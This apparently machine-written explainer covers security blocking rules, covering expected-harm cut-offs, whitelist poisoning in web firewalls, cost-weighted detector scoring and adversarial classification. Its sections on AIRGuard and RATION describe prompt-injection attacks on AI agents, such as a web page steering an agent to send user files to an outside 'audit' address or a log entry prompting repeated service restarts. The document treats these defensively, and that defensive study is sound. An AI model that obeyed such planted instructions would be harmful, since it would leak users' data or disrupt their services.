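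*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "and" form, also for AI agents. It addresses the risk that an agent may treat something it has read as permission to act. A web page can describe an outside address as an "audit" service, but that doesn't authorise the agent to send the user's files there. In AIRGuard, only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can give authority. Each grant records who issued it, which agent it applies to, which kinds of action and which targets it covers, and when it expires. It can expire after a number of steps, at a set time or when the task ends. Authority for a single step can be no wider than authority for the whole task.

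AIRGuard then rates the risk of sensitive actions as low, ambiguous or high, and uses the rating to choose a response, such as permitting the action, asking the user or blocking it. The rating can make the response stricter, but even a low rating can't authorise an action that the grant doesn't cover.

The "or" and "and" forms agree when an action is both listed and low-risk, because both permit it, and when it is neither, because neither does. They differ in the two mixed cases:

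| Action | "Or" form | "And" form |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, low-risk: a new text editor saves a note in a temporary folder (p = 5%, I = 2, product 0.1) | Permit | Block or ask |
| Listed, high-risk: OpenSSL encrypts the payroll archive at an unusual hour (p = 60%, I = 20, product 12) | Permit | Block or ask |

With a tolerance of 1, the "or" form gets the text editor right and probably gets OpenSSL wrong, while the "and" form does the reverse. The "and" form suits data that only a few known programs use, such as the payroll archive, because an administrator can list nearly all of them. It suits a home folder badly, since people keep installing new programs. An organisation could therefore use "and" for its most valuable data and "or" elsewhere. Sedgewick and colleagues give a similar example, in which an organisation blocks all unauthorised software on high-risk machines and only logs it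 on the others.

The "and" form is also useful only if the detector can distinguish normal use of listed actions from abuse. The Linux prototype's detector can't, so the prototype needs the "or" form. With "and", OpenSSL's score of 0.94 in the payroll archive would give a product of 18.8, and the system would block the approved nightly job every time.

### How AIRGuard performed

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard with four language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. AgentTrap is a set of 91 attacks hidden in add-on instructions and scripts, plus 50 ordinary tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 ordinary ones, in areas such as finance, law and coding. These are the results for two of the models, without and with the guard:

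| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

The guard stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On DTAP-150, it also made the four models fail 11 to 18 more ordinary tasks in every hundred. The "and" form can be expected to cause such failures when the grants don't cover everything a task needs. The models did worse with two rival defences, completing only 42–60% of the ordinary tasks.

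Whether the trade is good depends on how common attacks are. With Sonnet 4.6 on DTAP-150, the guard prevented 6 successes per 100 attacks and lost 18 of every 100 ordinary tasks. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, the guard would lose about 3,000 ordinary tasks for each successful attack it prevented.

The detailed records suggest that much of the protection came from the limits on authority. In one AgentTrap case, a script for adding a slide to a presentation also inserted a hidden note. The agent had authority to read, write and reply but not to run programs, so the guard stopped the script. It also stopped the agent from reading the main work folder, and the agent gave up on the task. A script without the hidden note would also have lacked authority to run. In another case, the guard refused access to one purchasing file but allowed access to seven others, and the attack failed because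 the agent never produced the supplier ranking the attacker wanted.

Seventeen attacks succeeded against the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 of them because the guard failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. Tighter grants might have stopped some of these attacks, but they would also have stopped more ordinary work.

Qin and colleagues also tried putting the policy into the model's instructions without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this cut successful attacks only from 22% to 17%, while the full guard cut them to 4%. The instructions alone did not reduce task completion, whereas the full guard reduced it from 86% to 75%.

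### Learning a whitelist from live traffic

Writing whitelist entries by hand is slow, but a system can learn them by observing normal activity. *WAPP* (2026), by researchers at the Egyptian security company Cyshield and a branch of Coventry University, examines what happens when the observed activity includes attacks. The paper studies web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website. The learned whitelist describes what each field on a page normally contains, such as its data type and punctuation, and the firewall blocks anything else.

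The researchers trained the system on 990 legitimate requests for a login page's username field, then added malicious requests that the existing firewall had failed to catch. With no malicious requests in the training data, the learned rule blocked all ten test attacks. When malicious requests made up 0.2% of the data, or about two requests, the rule let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% it let through all of them. A few malicious values were enough to add their punctuation to the list of acceptable characters. In a pilot test, the poisoned rule still blocked no legitimate requests, so it would have given users no reason to complain.

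A free-text comment field was unsafe even without poisoning. The learned rule let through three of the ten attacks because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

*WAPP* tries to solve this by filtering the evidence. It checks, among other things, whether the firewall flagged a request, whether the website answered it successfully, and whether similar requests came from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours. The most effective check accepts a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of a field's values. In a separate test where about 10% of the training data was malicious, all the checks together cut the share of attacks let through from 35% to 9%, and the share of rules that let through at least one attack from 73% to 11%. The paper combines these two figures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%.

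The 90% requirement is also very strict on legitimate text. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with filtering on, no attacks got through, even with 10% malicious data, but the system blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments. A comment like "Great product, arrived on time!" fails because most comments contain neither a comma nor an exclamation mark.

For usernames, a lower requirement seems better. When the researchers accepted characters found in 10% of values, wrongful blocks fell from 28 of 43 to none, and the rule still blocked all 13 attacks in that test. They didn't test this setting against poisoned data, but an attacker would need to get a character into 10% of values, far more than the 0.5% that did serious damage without filtering. On two fields with simple formats, a search box and a page number, learned rules also blocked all five attack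 variants that the firewall's standard rules had missed.

The system scores each learned rule by the amount of evidence behind it, but a high score doesn't mean the rule is safe to enforce. The username rule that blocked 28 of 43 legitimate names had a fairly high score of 0.77 out of 1. Many observations from many addresses show that a pattern is common, but not that the rule fits legitimate values missing from those observations. *WAPP* therefore recommends testing each rule on representative traffic before enforcing it.

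A poisoned entry would be more dangerous in the expected-harm rule than in this firewall. A web request that fits the firewall's learned list still has to pass its standard rules, so the two checks work in the "and" form. The expected-harm rule uses the "or" form, in which a matching entry switches the detector off. A whitelist built from a month of observed encryption could include ransomware that ran unnoticed during that month. Sedgewick and colleagues advise building a list of programs from a clean machine that no user has touched. That keeps malware off the list, but such a machine can't show which users need to encrypt which files, so somebody still has to write that part of each entry by hand.

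## Defender utility: scoring the rule by what its mistakes cost

With its strictest filter on, *WAPP* stopped every attack in one test but also blocked 27 of 30 legitimate entries. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Defender utility is a score that adds points for correct decisions and subtracts points for mistakes, in proportion to the benefit or loss. A tester can use it to compare detectors, cut-offs or whole rules.

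### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. F1 leaves out harmless actions that the system correctly permits, but it also gives missed harms and wrongful blocks the same weight:

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + missed harms + wrongful blocks)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a missed harm loses 1000 and a wrongful block loses 10. Here are two invented detectors:

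| | Correct blocks | Missed harms | Wrongful blocks | Accuracy | F1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 99.80% | 0.90 | 10,100 |
| Detector B | 99 | 1 | 100 | 98.99% | 0.66 | 2,000 |
| Permit everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.00% | 0 | 100,000 |

Detector B loses a fifth as much as detector A, but its accuracy and F1 are lower. Its accuracy is slightly below that of a system that permits everything.

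Tuning a system to maximise one of these measures also sets its cut-off. For accuracy the cut-off is 50%, because accuracy measures expected loss only when both kinds of error cause equal losses (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*). For F1, *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that the best cut-off on calibrated scores is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. A detector whose best F1 is 0.97 should therefore block at 48.5%, and one whose best F1 is 0.40 should block at 20%. This cut-off depends on how good the detector is, not on the losses, which in the example call for a cut-off of about 1% for any detector.

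Accuracy is still the usual metric for yes/no classifiers. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated such classifiers reported accuracy.

### The Linux prototype's score

Begovic and colleagues avoided this problem in principle by scoring their ransomware prototype with:

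U = 10 × correct blocks − 50 × missed harms − 1 × wrongful blocks

The weights were set in advance, based on experience of responding to incidents, and the score was used for several design choices. For example, it helped to select the 36 measurements, because utility peaked at that number.

The formula implies a cut-off. If an action is harmful with probability p, blocking it earns 10p − (1 − p) on average and permitting it earns −50p. Blocking is better when

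10p − (1 − p) > −50p, or 61p > 1

so the system should block at any probability above 1/61, or about 1.6%. In the terms used earlier, H is 60 (the 50 points for a miss plus the 10 that a correct block would have earned) and B is 1.

The prototype's model blocks at 0.50, about thirty times the 1.6% cut-off. But applying a 1.6% cut-off to the model's raw scores would have blocked every program, because even ordinary ones scored at least 0.02. Either the raw scores aren't probabilities of harm or the weights don't reflect what the researchers wanted, and both seem to be true.

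The weights are hard to reconcile with the paper's reasoning. The paper describes the losses from a missed encryption as "orders of magnitude larger than the annoyance of a benign block", but the formula weights them 50 times as heavily, which is less than two orders of magnitude. The formula also scores decisions by whether an action is encryption rather than whether it is harmful, so blocking a user's innocent use of GnuPG earns 10 points instead of losing one.

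### Recomputing the cut-off sweep

The researchers chose 0.50 after trying three cut-offs and reporting the utility of each. Precision (the share of blocks that are correct) and recall (the share of encryptions the system catches) are enough to check those figures. For each encryption in the test, the number of correct blocks is the recall, the number of misses is 1 − recall, and the number of wrongful blocks is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. At 0.50, for example, the utility per encryption is

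10 × 0.97 − 50 × 0.03 − 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.97 = 9.7 − 1.5 − 0.03 ≈ 8.2

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Correct blocks | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Utility per encryption | Utility in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +9.9 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 9.3 | 1920 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +9.7 | −1.5 | −0.03 | 8.2 | 1950 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 | +9.0 | −5.0 | −0.01 | 4.0 | 1680 |

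The formula therefore favours a cut-off of 0.30, but the paper reports the highest utility at 0.50. The reported totals also don't fit a single set of tests. Dividing each total by the utility per encryption gives 205 encryptions at 0.30, 239 at 0.50 and 421 at 0.70, but the number of encryptions shouldn't depend on the cut-off.

Rounding can't explain the difference. Even with the least favourable rounding of precision and recall, utility per encryption is at least 9.0 at the 0.30 cut-off and at most 8.5 at 0.50. The use of medians is also an unlikely explanation. Each figure in the paper is the median of three runs, so the precision, recall and utility in a row may come from different runs. But within a run, lowering the cut-off never catches fewer encryptions, and it reduces utility only if it adds more than 60 wrongful blocks for each extra encryption caught, whereas the reported precision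 and recall imply about one.

The paper's totals may contain a copying error. With 205 encryptions, the formula gives 1,916 at 0.30 and 1,675 at 0.50. The paper reports similar totals of 1,920 for 0.30 and 1,680 for 0.70, so the total for 0.50 may have ended up in the row for 0.70, but that would not explain the 1,950 reported for 0.50. A revised version of the paper repeats all three totals. Even if they were right, 0.50 would lead 0.30 by 30 points, half the value of catching one more encryption.

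The paper also says that its conclusions hold for any missed-harm weight from 20 to 100, and refers readers to the same sweep for the evidence. The sweep varies only the cut-off. The missing test is easy to run on the published precision and recall:

| Missed-harm weight | Utility per encryption at 0.30 | At 0.50 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.7 | −1.0 |

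The ranking is indeed stable across the range, but 0.30 is always the best of the three.

### How the share of harmful actions changes the result

The case for 0.30 depends on how much harmless activity the test contained. If the sweep had the same even mix as the training data, a system that blocked everything would score 10 − 1 = 9 points per encryption, more than the model scores at 0.50. A test in which blocking everything scores that well contains too little harmless activity to represent a working computer.

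On a real machine, 0.50 may be a better cut-off than 0.30. If one action in 61 is an encryption, the base-rate correction described earlier converts a score of 0.50, from a detector calibrated on equal numbers of each class, to a probability of 1/61. The cut-off on the raw score should be higher where encryption is rarer, reaching 0.994 at one action in 10,000.

The weights also determine when the detector is worth using. At 0.50, the model catches 97% of encryptions, gaining 58.2 points per encryption over permitting everything. It wrongly blocks about 1% of harmless activity at best, so it breaks even at about 5,800 harmless actions per encryption. On a machine where encryptions are rarer than that, the system would score higher with the model turned off, unless a whitelist removed most of the wrongful blocks. An administrator who finds this absurd for ransomware would need to give a missed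 harm a weight far above 50.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the base rate into the score itself. They measure losses in units of one false alarm and calculate the expected loss per session as

(1 − π) × (share of harmless sessions flagged) + π × C × (share of intrusions missed)

where π is the base rate and C is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. They took the base rate from a 1998 test by the US military's research agency DARPA, which had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions on a simulated air force network. With C = 500, one detector did best at a setting that caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 15 harmless sessions in 100,000. Its expected loss was 0.009 per session, compared with 0.033 for ignoring all alarms and about 1 for treating every session as an intrusion.

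They also calculate when to overrule the detector. Below about 7 intrusions per 100 million sessions, the operator should ignore its alarms. Above about 7 per 1,000 sessions, the operator should respond to every session, flagged or not, because the 28% of intrusions the detector misses would cause greater losses than the false alarms. A ranking measure such as the area under the detector's performance curve can't give either limit because it doesn't include the losses or the base rate.

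### Two detectors together

The paper reports a utility of 1880 for the prototype's rule layer, 1950 for its model and 2050 for the combination, which blocks when either fires. The combination's 100-point lead over the model is small, since each extra encryption caught is worth 60 points. Catching two more encryptions while making 20 more wrongful blocks would produce the same gain.

Ulvila and Gaffney found much larger gains from pairing detectors. Adding an equally good, independent detector cut the expected loss from 0.009 to less than 0.003, and even adding one that was worse at every setting cut it to about 0.005. These gains depend on the detectors being independent. If two independent detectors each miss 3% of encryptions, together they miss only 0.09%. The prototype's layers use the same 36 measurements, so they probably tend to miss the same programs. If the model's recall of 0.97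 and its utility of 1950 are both right, the combination's utility of 2050 means it still misses about 2%.

By the formula, it is better to block only when both of the two equally good detectors fire, rather than when either does, if fewer than about one session in four million is an intrusion. Intrusions are then so rare that avoiding false alarms matters more than catching the last few. The paper gives the limit once as 2.5 in a million and once as 2.5 in ten million, and the smaller figure is consistent with its formula.

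### Scoring each case by its own impact

A formula with fixed weights can't measure the main advantage of the expected-harm rule. Suppose a harmful action loses 1 in a temporary folder and 19 in the payroll archive, and a test includes 100 harmful actions in temporary folders and 10 in the archive. Two rules cause the same number of wrongful blocks:

| | Missed in temporary folders | Missed in the archive | Prototype's utility, before wrongful blocks | Actual damage |
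|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off everywhere | 2 | 5 | 680 | 97 |
| Expected-harm rule | 20 | 0 | −100 | 20 |

The prototype's formula ranks the expected-harm rule far lower, although the rule allows about a fifth of the damage. A suitable score would add up the actual damage H from each missed harm and the actual loss B from each wrongful block. These values should come from a source independent of the rule's settings, such as records of past incidents. Otherwise, a rule with badly chosen impact weights will still score well, because the tester will measure the damage with the same weights.

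Lee, Fan and colleagues built a score of this kind in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* by multiplying a base damage for each type of attack by the importance of the target. Taking over an administrator's account has a base damage of 100, a denial-of-service attack (one that makes a system unavailable) 30, and a simple scan of the network 2. A firewall has an importance of 5, a mail server 4, a Unix workstation 2 and a Windows PC 1. A denial-of-service attack therefore scores 150 on a firewall and 60 on a Unix workstation.

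Lee and colleagues also count the cost of responding, which depends on the attack and the target. A false alarm can incur this cost plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate work. They suggest setting the penalty equal to the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, since a wrongful block also stops someone from using it.

This penalty raises the cut-off considerably. Suppose a detector suspects that a user is taking over the administrator's account on a firewall. Ignoring a real attack loses 500 and responding to it loses 200, so H is 300. Responding to a false alarm loses 200 plus a penalty of 150, so B is 350. The system should respond only when the probability exceeds 350/650, or 54%. On a Windows PC all the figures are a fifth as large, so the cut-off is still 54%. A device's importance changes the size of the losses, but not the cut-off if it multiplies both kinds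 of loss equally.

The researchers tested six models on the DARPA data. A perfect detector would have had a total loss of 24,046, and ignoring every attack would have lost 38,256. The system responded only when the expected damage exceeded the cost of the response, and just logged attacks such as simple scans. This kept the losses between 24,646 and 25,776. Responding to every detected attack raised the losses by about 2,500. That increase is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models, so the rule for when to respond mattered more here than the choice of detector.

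The experiment is weaker evidence that error rates are misleading. The researchers report no strong correlation between error rate and cost, but the correlation is about 0.9 across the six models in their results. The model with the fewest errors didn't have the lowest cost, but it came within 0.5% of it. The researchers also assumed that a correct response prevents all further damage, which isn't true when detection is late.

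Card fraud is easier to score because each transaction has a dollar value. Lee and colleagues describe a practice in which a card company authorises a suspicious payment if the amount is below the cost of investigating it. If an investigation costs $50, the company would let through a $40 payment even if it was certainly fraudulent. Missing ten such payments costs $400, far less than missing a single $6,000 payment. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues applied this approach to computer intrusions in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*. Ulvila and Gaffney object that their method adds up the losses from simulated trials without using everything known about how a detector performs at other settings.

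A complete score would also account for the computing resources the detector uses. Lee and colleagues keep resource use separate because they found no common unit for computing time and damage. The prototype's utility score leaves it out, so the system isn't penalized for using half of the workstation's memory.

### Net benefit, and what to do when the costs are uncertain

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which needs only the cut-off t that the decision-maker considers right:

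net benefit = (correct blocks / all actions) − (wrongful blocks / all actions) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals B/H, so it converts wrongful blocks into the equivalent number of missed harms. In the example with H = 1000 and B = 10, it is 1/100. Detector B's 99 correct blocks and 100 wrongful blocks are then worth as much as 98 correct blocks with no mistakes, compared with 89.9 for detector A. Permitting everything has a net benefit of zero, so a detector with a negative net benefit is worse than having no detector. When H and B are fixed, net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as defender utility. At t = 1/61, for example, both rank the prototype's cut-off of 0.30 above 0.50 and 0.70.

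Often nobody knows the costs well enough to pick one value of t. Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a range of plausible values and averaging the loss over it. Their method adapts the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The ordinary Brier score reflects every cut-off from 0 to 100%, including many that no one would use. The adapted version treats predictions above the range as if they were at the top and those below as if they were at the bottom, because how far a prediction lies outside the range doesn't affect any decision made with a cut-off inside it.

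In one example, guidelines disagree about whether to offer women a preventive breast-cancer drug when their risk reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model adjusted to work well around 2% had a worse ordinary Brier score than the alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263, where lower is better) but a better score within the disputed range (0.000545 against 0.000662). A hospital relying on the ordinary score would have chosen the wrong model for this decision.

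For the Linux prototype, missed-harm weights from 20 to 100 imply cut-offs from 3.2% down to 0.9%. A tester could compare detectors over that range and ignore how well they distinguish a 40% probability from a 60% one. The detectors' scores would first need calibration on realistic activity, because the method assumes that decision-makers can treat them as probabilities and that the base rate stays the same in use. It also assumes that acting on a prediction imposes the same direct burden whether the prediction is right or wrong, which is a better fit for a drug with side effects than for blocking an action.

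All these scores suit decisions that don't affect one another. If reviewers can examine only 50 actions a day, Flores and colleagues would instead measure how many of the 50 top-ranked actions are harmful, because sending reviewers one more action means leaving another out.

### Whose utility?

The term "defender utility" doesn't specify whose losses count. Suppose an online marketplace wrongly locks a seller's account for a day, and the seller loses $2,000 while the marketplace loses $40 in commission. If failing to lock a fraudulent account costs the marketplace $2,000, counting only its own losses gives a cut-off of 40/2,040, or about 2%. Counting the seller's loss as well raises B to $2,040 and the cut-off to about 50%. When the probability of fraud is between those two cut-offs, locking accounts saves the marketplace money but does more harm than good overall. Meta's limits on lost active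 days protect users only to the extent that their losses affect something Meta measures.

Inside an organisation the same problem is milder, because the employer bears part of the loss when work stops. Ulvila and Gaffney include users' losses from a slower system in the cost of a false alarm, and call them less obvious than the investigator's time. The prototype's formula gives a wrongful block a weight of 1 because it treats the block as an annoyance. If the block stops a payroll run and should have a weight of 20, the cut-off rises from 1.6% to 25%. With that weight, and if the sweep had equal numbers of encrypting and other actions, a cut-off of 0.50 becomes better than 0.30 once harmless actions outnumber encryptions by about three to one, instead of 54 to one.

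Total losses also do not show who bears them. A thousand wrongful blocks a year have the same utility whether they fall on a thousand employees once each or on 20 programmers 50 times each. The second pattern is more likely for the prototype, since compiling was one of the main causes of its wrongful blocks. Begovic and colleagues list fairness among their research questions, but they answer that the system blocks only on evidence and penalises missed encryptions more heavily. That addresses the defender's priorities but not how the blocks are distributed among users. Reporting wrongful blocks per user or department beside the total would show the distribution.

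Telling users about a block and letting them appeal can reduce the loss from a wrongful one. In the prototype, notifying users is left to future work, so someone whose program can no longer save files may spend hours looking for a fault in the program or the disk. Suppose each hour of a wrongful block causes a loss of 5, and an unexplained block lasts eight hours, for a total loss of 40. If a message explains the block and a reviewer lifts it within an hour, the loss is 5 for the hour plus 2 for the review, or 7. With a net damage of H = 1000, the cut-off could then fall from 3.8% to 0.7%, which would let the system stop more attacks.

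That calculation assumes everyone appeals. If only half do, the average loss is 23.5 and the cut-off should be 2.3%. An organisation that sets its cut-off as if all wrongful blocks lasted an hour would block too much, and the people who don't know how to appeal, or don't dare to, would bear most of the extra loss. An appeal also comes too late for work with a deadline. If a block makes the company miss a pay run, a reviewer can restore access the next morning, but the employees will still be paid late.

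## Opponents who adapt and harm that accumulates

The derivation of the expected-harm rule makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the evidence about an action doesn't depend on the rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can change the evidence. The second is that the system can decide on each action separately, but many permitted actions can together cause a large loss.

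### Attackers who know the rule

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, treat detection as a game. The defender sees what a user does and decides whether to flag that user as an attacker. Honest users follow a fixed pattern of behaviour that both sides know. An attacker chooses what to do, earns a reward R for it, and pays a penalty D if the defender flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus B for each honest user it flags. If π is the share of users who are attackers, the defender's average loss per user is

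π × (R − D × chance of flagging the attacker) + (1 − π) × B × (share of honest users flagged)

Here is an invented example. Users copy a small, medium or large number of files from a shared drive, and the rewards to an attacker are 10, 20 and 30. Of the honest users, 70% make small copies, 20% medium and 10% large. One user in ten is an attacker, D is 40 and B is 10. An attacker who knows the rule will pick whichever copy pays best under it:

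| Rule | Attacker's best choice | Loss from attackers | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Large | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Flag large copies | Medium | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Flag medium and large copies | Small | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Choose at random among these three (50%, 25%, 25%) | All equally good | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

No fixed rule is stable here. If the defender always flags large copies, the attacker makes medium ones. The defender then does better to flag medium copies, and the attacker goes back to large ones. The defender therefore has to randomise at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

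The percentages are chosen to make the attacker indifferent among the sizes. Each step up in size adds 10 to the reward, so the chance of detection has to rise by 10/40, or 25 percentage points. The random rule never flags small copies, but it flags medium ones 25% of the time and large ones 50% of the time, so each choice earns the attacker 10 on average. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only rules that flag everything above some level of reward. Except at the ends of the range, the weight on each level is the increase in reward at that level divided by D.

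The attacker also randomises, making medium and large copies in the same ratio as honest users do. In the example, that ratio is two to one, and the attacker makes medium copies 45% of the time and large ones 22.5%. Medium and large copies then each have a 20% chance of coming from an attacker, which equals the cut-off B/(B + H) derived earlier, with H = D = 40. At the cut-off, the defender loses the same on average whether or not it flags the copy, so the attacker's adjustment means that even a perfectly calibrated probability no longer helps the defender decide.

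### What this means for a published tolerance

If an organisation publishes a fixed τ and its impact weights, an attacker can look for the most rewarding action whose probability times impact stays below τ. Keeping τ secret helps until the attacker works it out from what the system blocks. The random rule is more robust because its loss of 1.9 doesn't depend on what the attacker does. This holds even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as it doesn't know which rule is in force today.

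An expected-harm system could do the same by drawing τ at random from a range. It would have to keep each value for a while, since an attacker could otherwise repeat a blocked request until it passed. Randomising can also be unfair to honest users, because two employees who run the same backup may get different answers, and a reviewer who hears an appeal can't point to a consistent rule.

The result gives some support to impact weights. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that a classifier should combine its evidence according to what the attacker stands to gain, whereas a standard method such as logistic regression fixes the shape of its boundary regardless of the attacker's goal. An impact weight reflects the attacker's gain if that gain roughly matches the defender's loss.

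The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected, which is realistic for a malicious phone app that earns money until the app store removes it. It doesn't fit spam, where a filter that catches the message prevents any gain, or a system that blocks ransomware at its first write. Even if a block in the example also cancelled the reward, the best rule would still be random, but it would block 17% of medium copies and 29% of large ones. The model also assumes a single round, one type of attacker and a penalty that doesn't grow with the attack.

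Better evidence may lose some of its value once attackers adapt to it. In one simulation, the defender counted visits to a valuable server, then added a second measurement, the proportion of a user's connections that failed. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker was unaware of the new measurement, then lost most of that gain once the attacker adapted, though it stayed above its original level. A test soon after a new detector's launch will therefore tend to overstate its lasting value.

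### Provoking blocks

Some attackers want to trigger a block. If an attacker can make a harmless program's activity look like ransomware, the system will block legitimate work. The attacker's gain is then B, the loss from a wrongful block, which the calculations so far have treated as accidental.

The expected-harm rule is most vulnerable to this where the stakes are highest, because it locks people out on much weaker evidence there. It blocks access to the payroll archive when the detector's probability reaches 5%, compared with 50% for the temporary folder.

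Begovic and colleagues answer that critical services on their Linux prototype run outside the domain where the detectors can block actions. This protects those services from blocks that an attacker provokes, but the programs inside the domain share their switches, so provoking a block in one stops the others too.

Suppose an hour's block causes a loss of 5 for each program it stops, so a block that stops all 30 programs sharing a switch loses 150. With H = 1000, the correct cut-off rises from 0.5% for one program to 13% for the shared switch, and the administrator must choose between frequent disruption and a much more lenient detector. Blocking single processes would be better. Blocks that expire, or that a reviewer can lift quickly, would also reduce what an attacker gains by provoking them. Escalating to reviewers doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker can flood them with suspicious-looking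 requests and delay everyone else's.

### A hundred actions just below the tolerance

Suppose a harmful action in the payroll archive does 19 units of damage and a wrongful block loses 1 unit, so the exact impact weight is 20 and the tolerance is 1. An action with a 4.5% probability of harm has a product of 0.9, which is below the tolerance, so the system permits it. If 100 such actions arrive, the system permits them all, even though their products add up to 90 times the tolerance for one action.

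Whether this is a mistake depends on how the actions are related. If 100 unrelated programs perform one action each, permitting them all loses 85.5 on average and blocking them all loses 95.5. Permitting each action was right, and so was permitting all of them, unless the organisation can't withstand losing that much.

The answer changes if a single program performs all 100 actions and is either malicious throughout or harmless throughout. Blocking it at the start causes at most one wrongful block, an expected loss of about 0.96, and prevents all 85.5 of the expected harm. The rule goes wrong because it compares the loss from stopping the entire program with the damage from one write, rather than with all the damage the program could do if it kept running.

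Documents can also do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Cheng and colleagues describe this "aggregation problem", in which someone reads many documents of low sensitivity and ends up with a highly sensitive collection. They suggest treating each document as if it had a small chance of belonging to the higher level. Suppose 100 documents would each do damage of 10 if leaked, but the full set would do damage of 10,000. Giving each document a 1% chance of the higher value raises its estimated impact to about 110, so reading all 100 counts as about 11,000. The drawback is that reading only one document also counts as about 110, eleven times the damage it would do by itself.

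### Risk credit and the risk market

Cheng and colleagues proposed limiting total risk by giving each employee a line of risk credit. Employees draw on it for accesses that the policy would normally discourage, and the organisation raises or lowers each employee's limit according to the results they achieve through those accesses.

The motivating example is a brokerage, where a hedge fund manager sometimes needs detailed information about one company before a large bet. A fixed policy would give the manager access either to nearly all the firm's secrets or only to summaries. A risk budget lets the manager see the details for any company, but not for all of them.

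The paper describes two ways to count risk against a user's allowance, and only the second solves the problem of the 100 actions. In the general proposal, the system counts only risk above the "soft boundary", below which it permits an access without precautions. If that boundary is 1, 100 actions with a risk of 0.9 each use none of the allowance. The paper's statement that the total risk always stays below the sum of all credit lines is therefore wrong for this version. In the version for System S, an IBM prototype for analysing streams of data, the organisation sets a maximum total risk and divides it among its employees. The system deducts the full risk of each query from the user's share, so a share of 10 would cover 11 of the 100 actions.

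The paper also outlined a market in which the organisation would issue a fixed number of risk units and employees would trade them for an internal currency with some real monetary value. Someone who knew of a promising use for a risky access could buy units from colleagues who didn't. Because managers often don't know who needs what, trading could help move risk to where it is most useful. But a high bid shows only that the buyer badly wants the information, so it doesn't distinguish an honest employee from a spy. The paper left the details to further research and reported no trial.

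### How RATION limits a whole task

RATION, a system Du and colleagues described in October 2026, applies limits to everything an AI agent does during a task. It mainly defends against instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. In one of their examples, an agent reads a log entry that contains an instruction to restart a service. The agent has permission to do so, and one restart is harmless, but repeated restarts keep the service offline.

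Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit constraints. These can restrict a value (send email only to this address), a single action (transfer at most $200) or a total (send at most three emails). The model also assigns the task to a category, such as scheduling or payments, which has its own limits based on past runs without attacks:

- The agent may use only tools that appeared in past runs of that category.
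- The total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) each have a limit at the 95th percentile of past runs.

A simple program then checks each tool call before it runs. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a call would exceed one of the three numerical limits, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the call is necessary. The agent can propose the call again. After each intervention, the program raises that limit by half.

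The numerical limits are therefore more like repeated reminders than a budget. If the limit starts at 10 calls, it rises to 15, 22.5, 34, 51, 76 and 114, so an agent that insists every time can make 100 calls after six interventions. These limits work only if the agent changes its mind when asked. The explicit totals don't loosen, so they do cap what the agent can do.

### Attack success and task completion

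Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. The table gives results without and with the system:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
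| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

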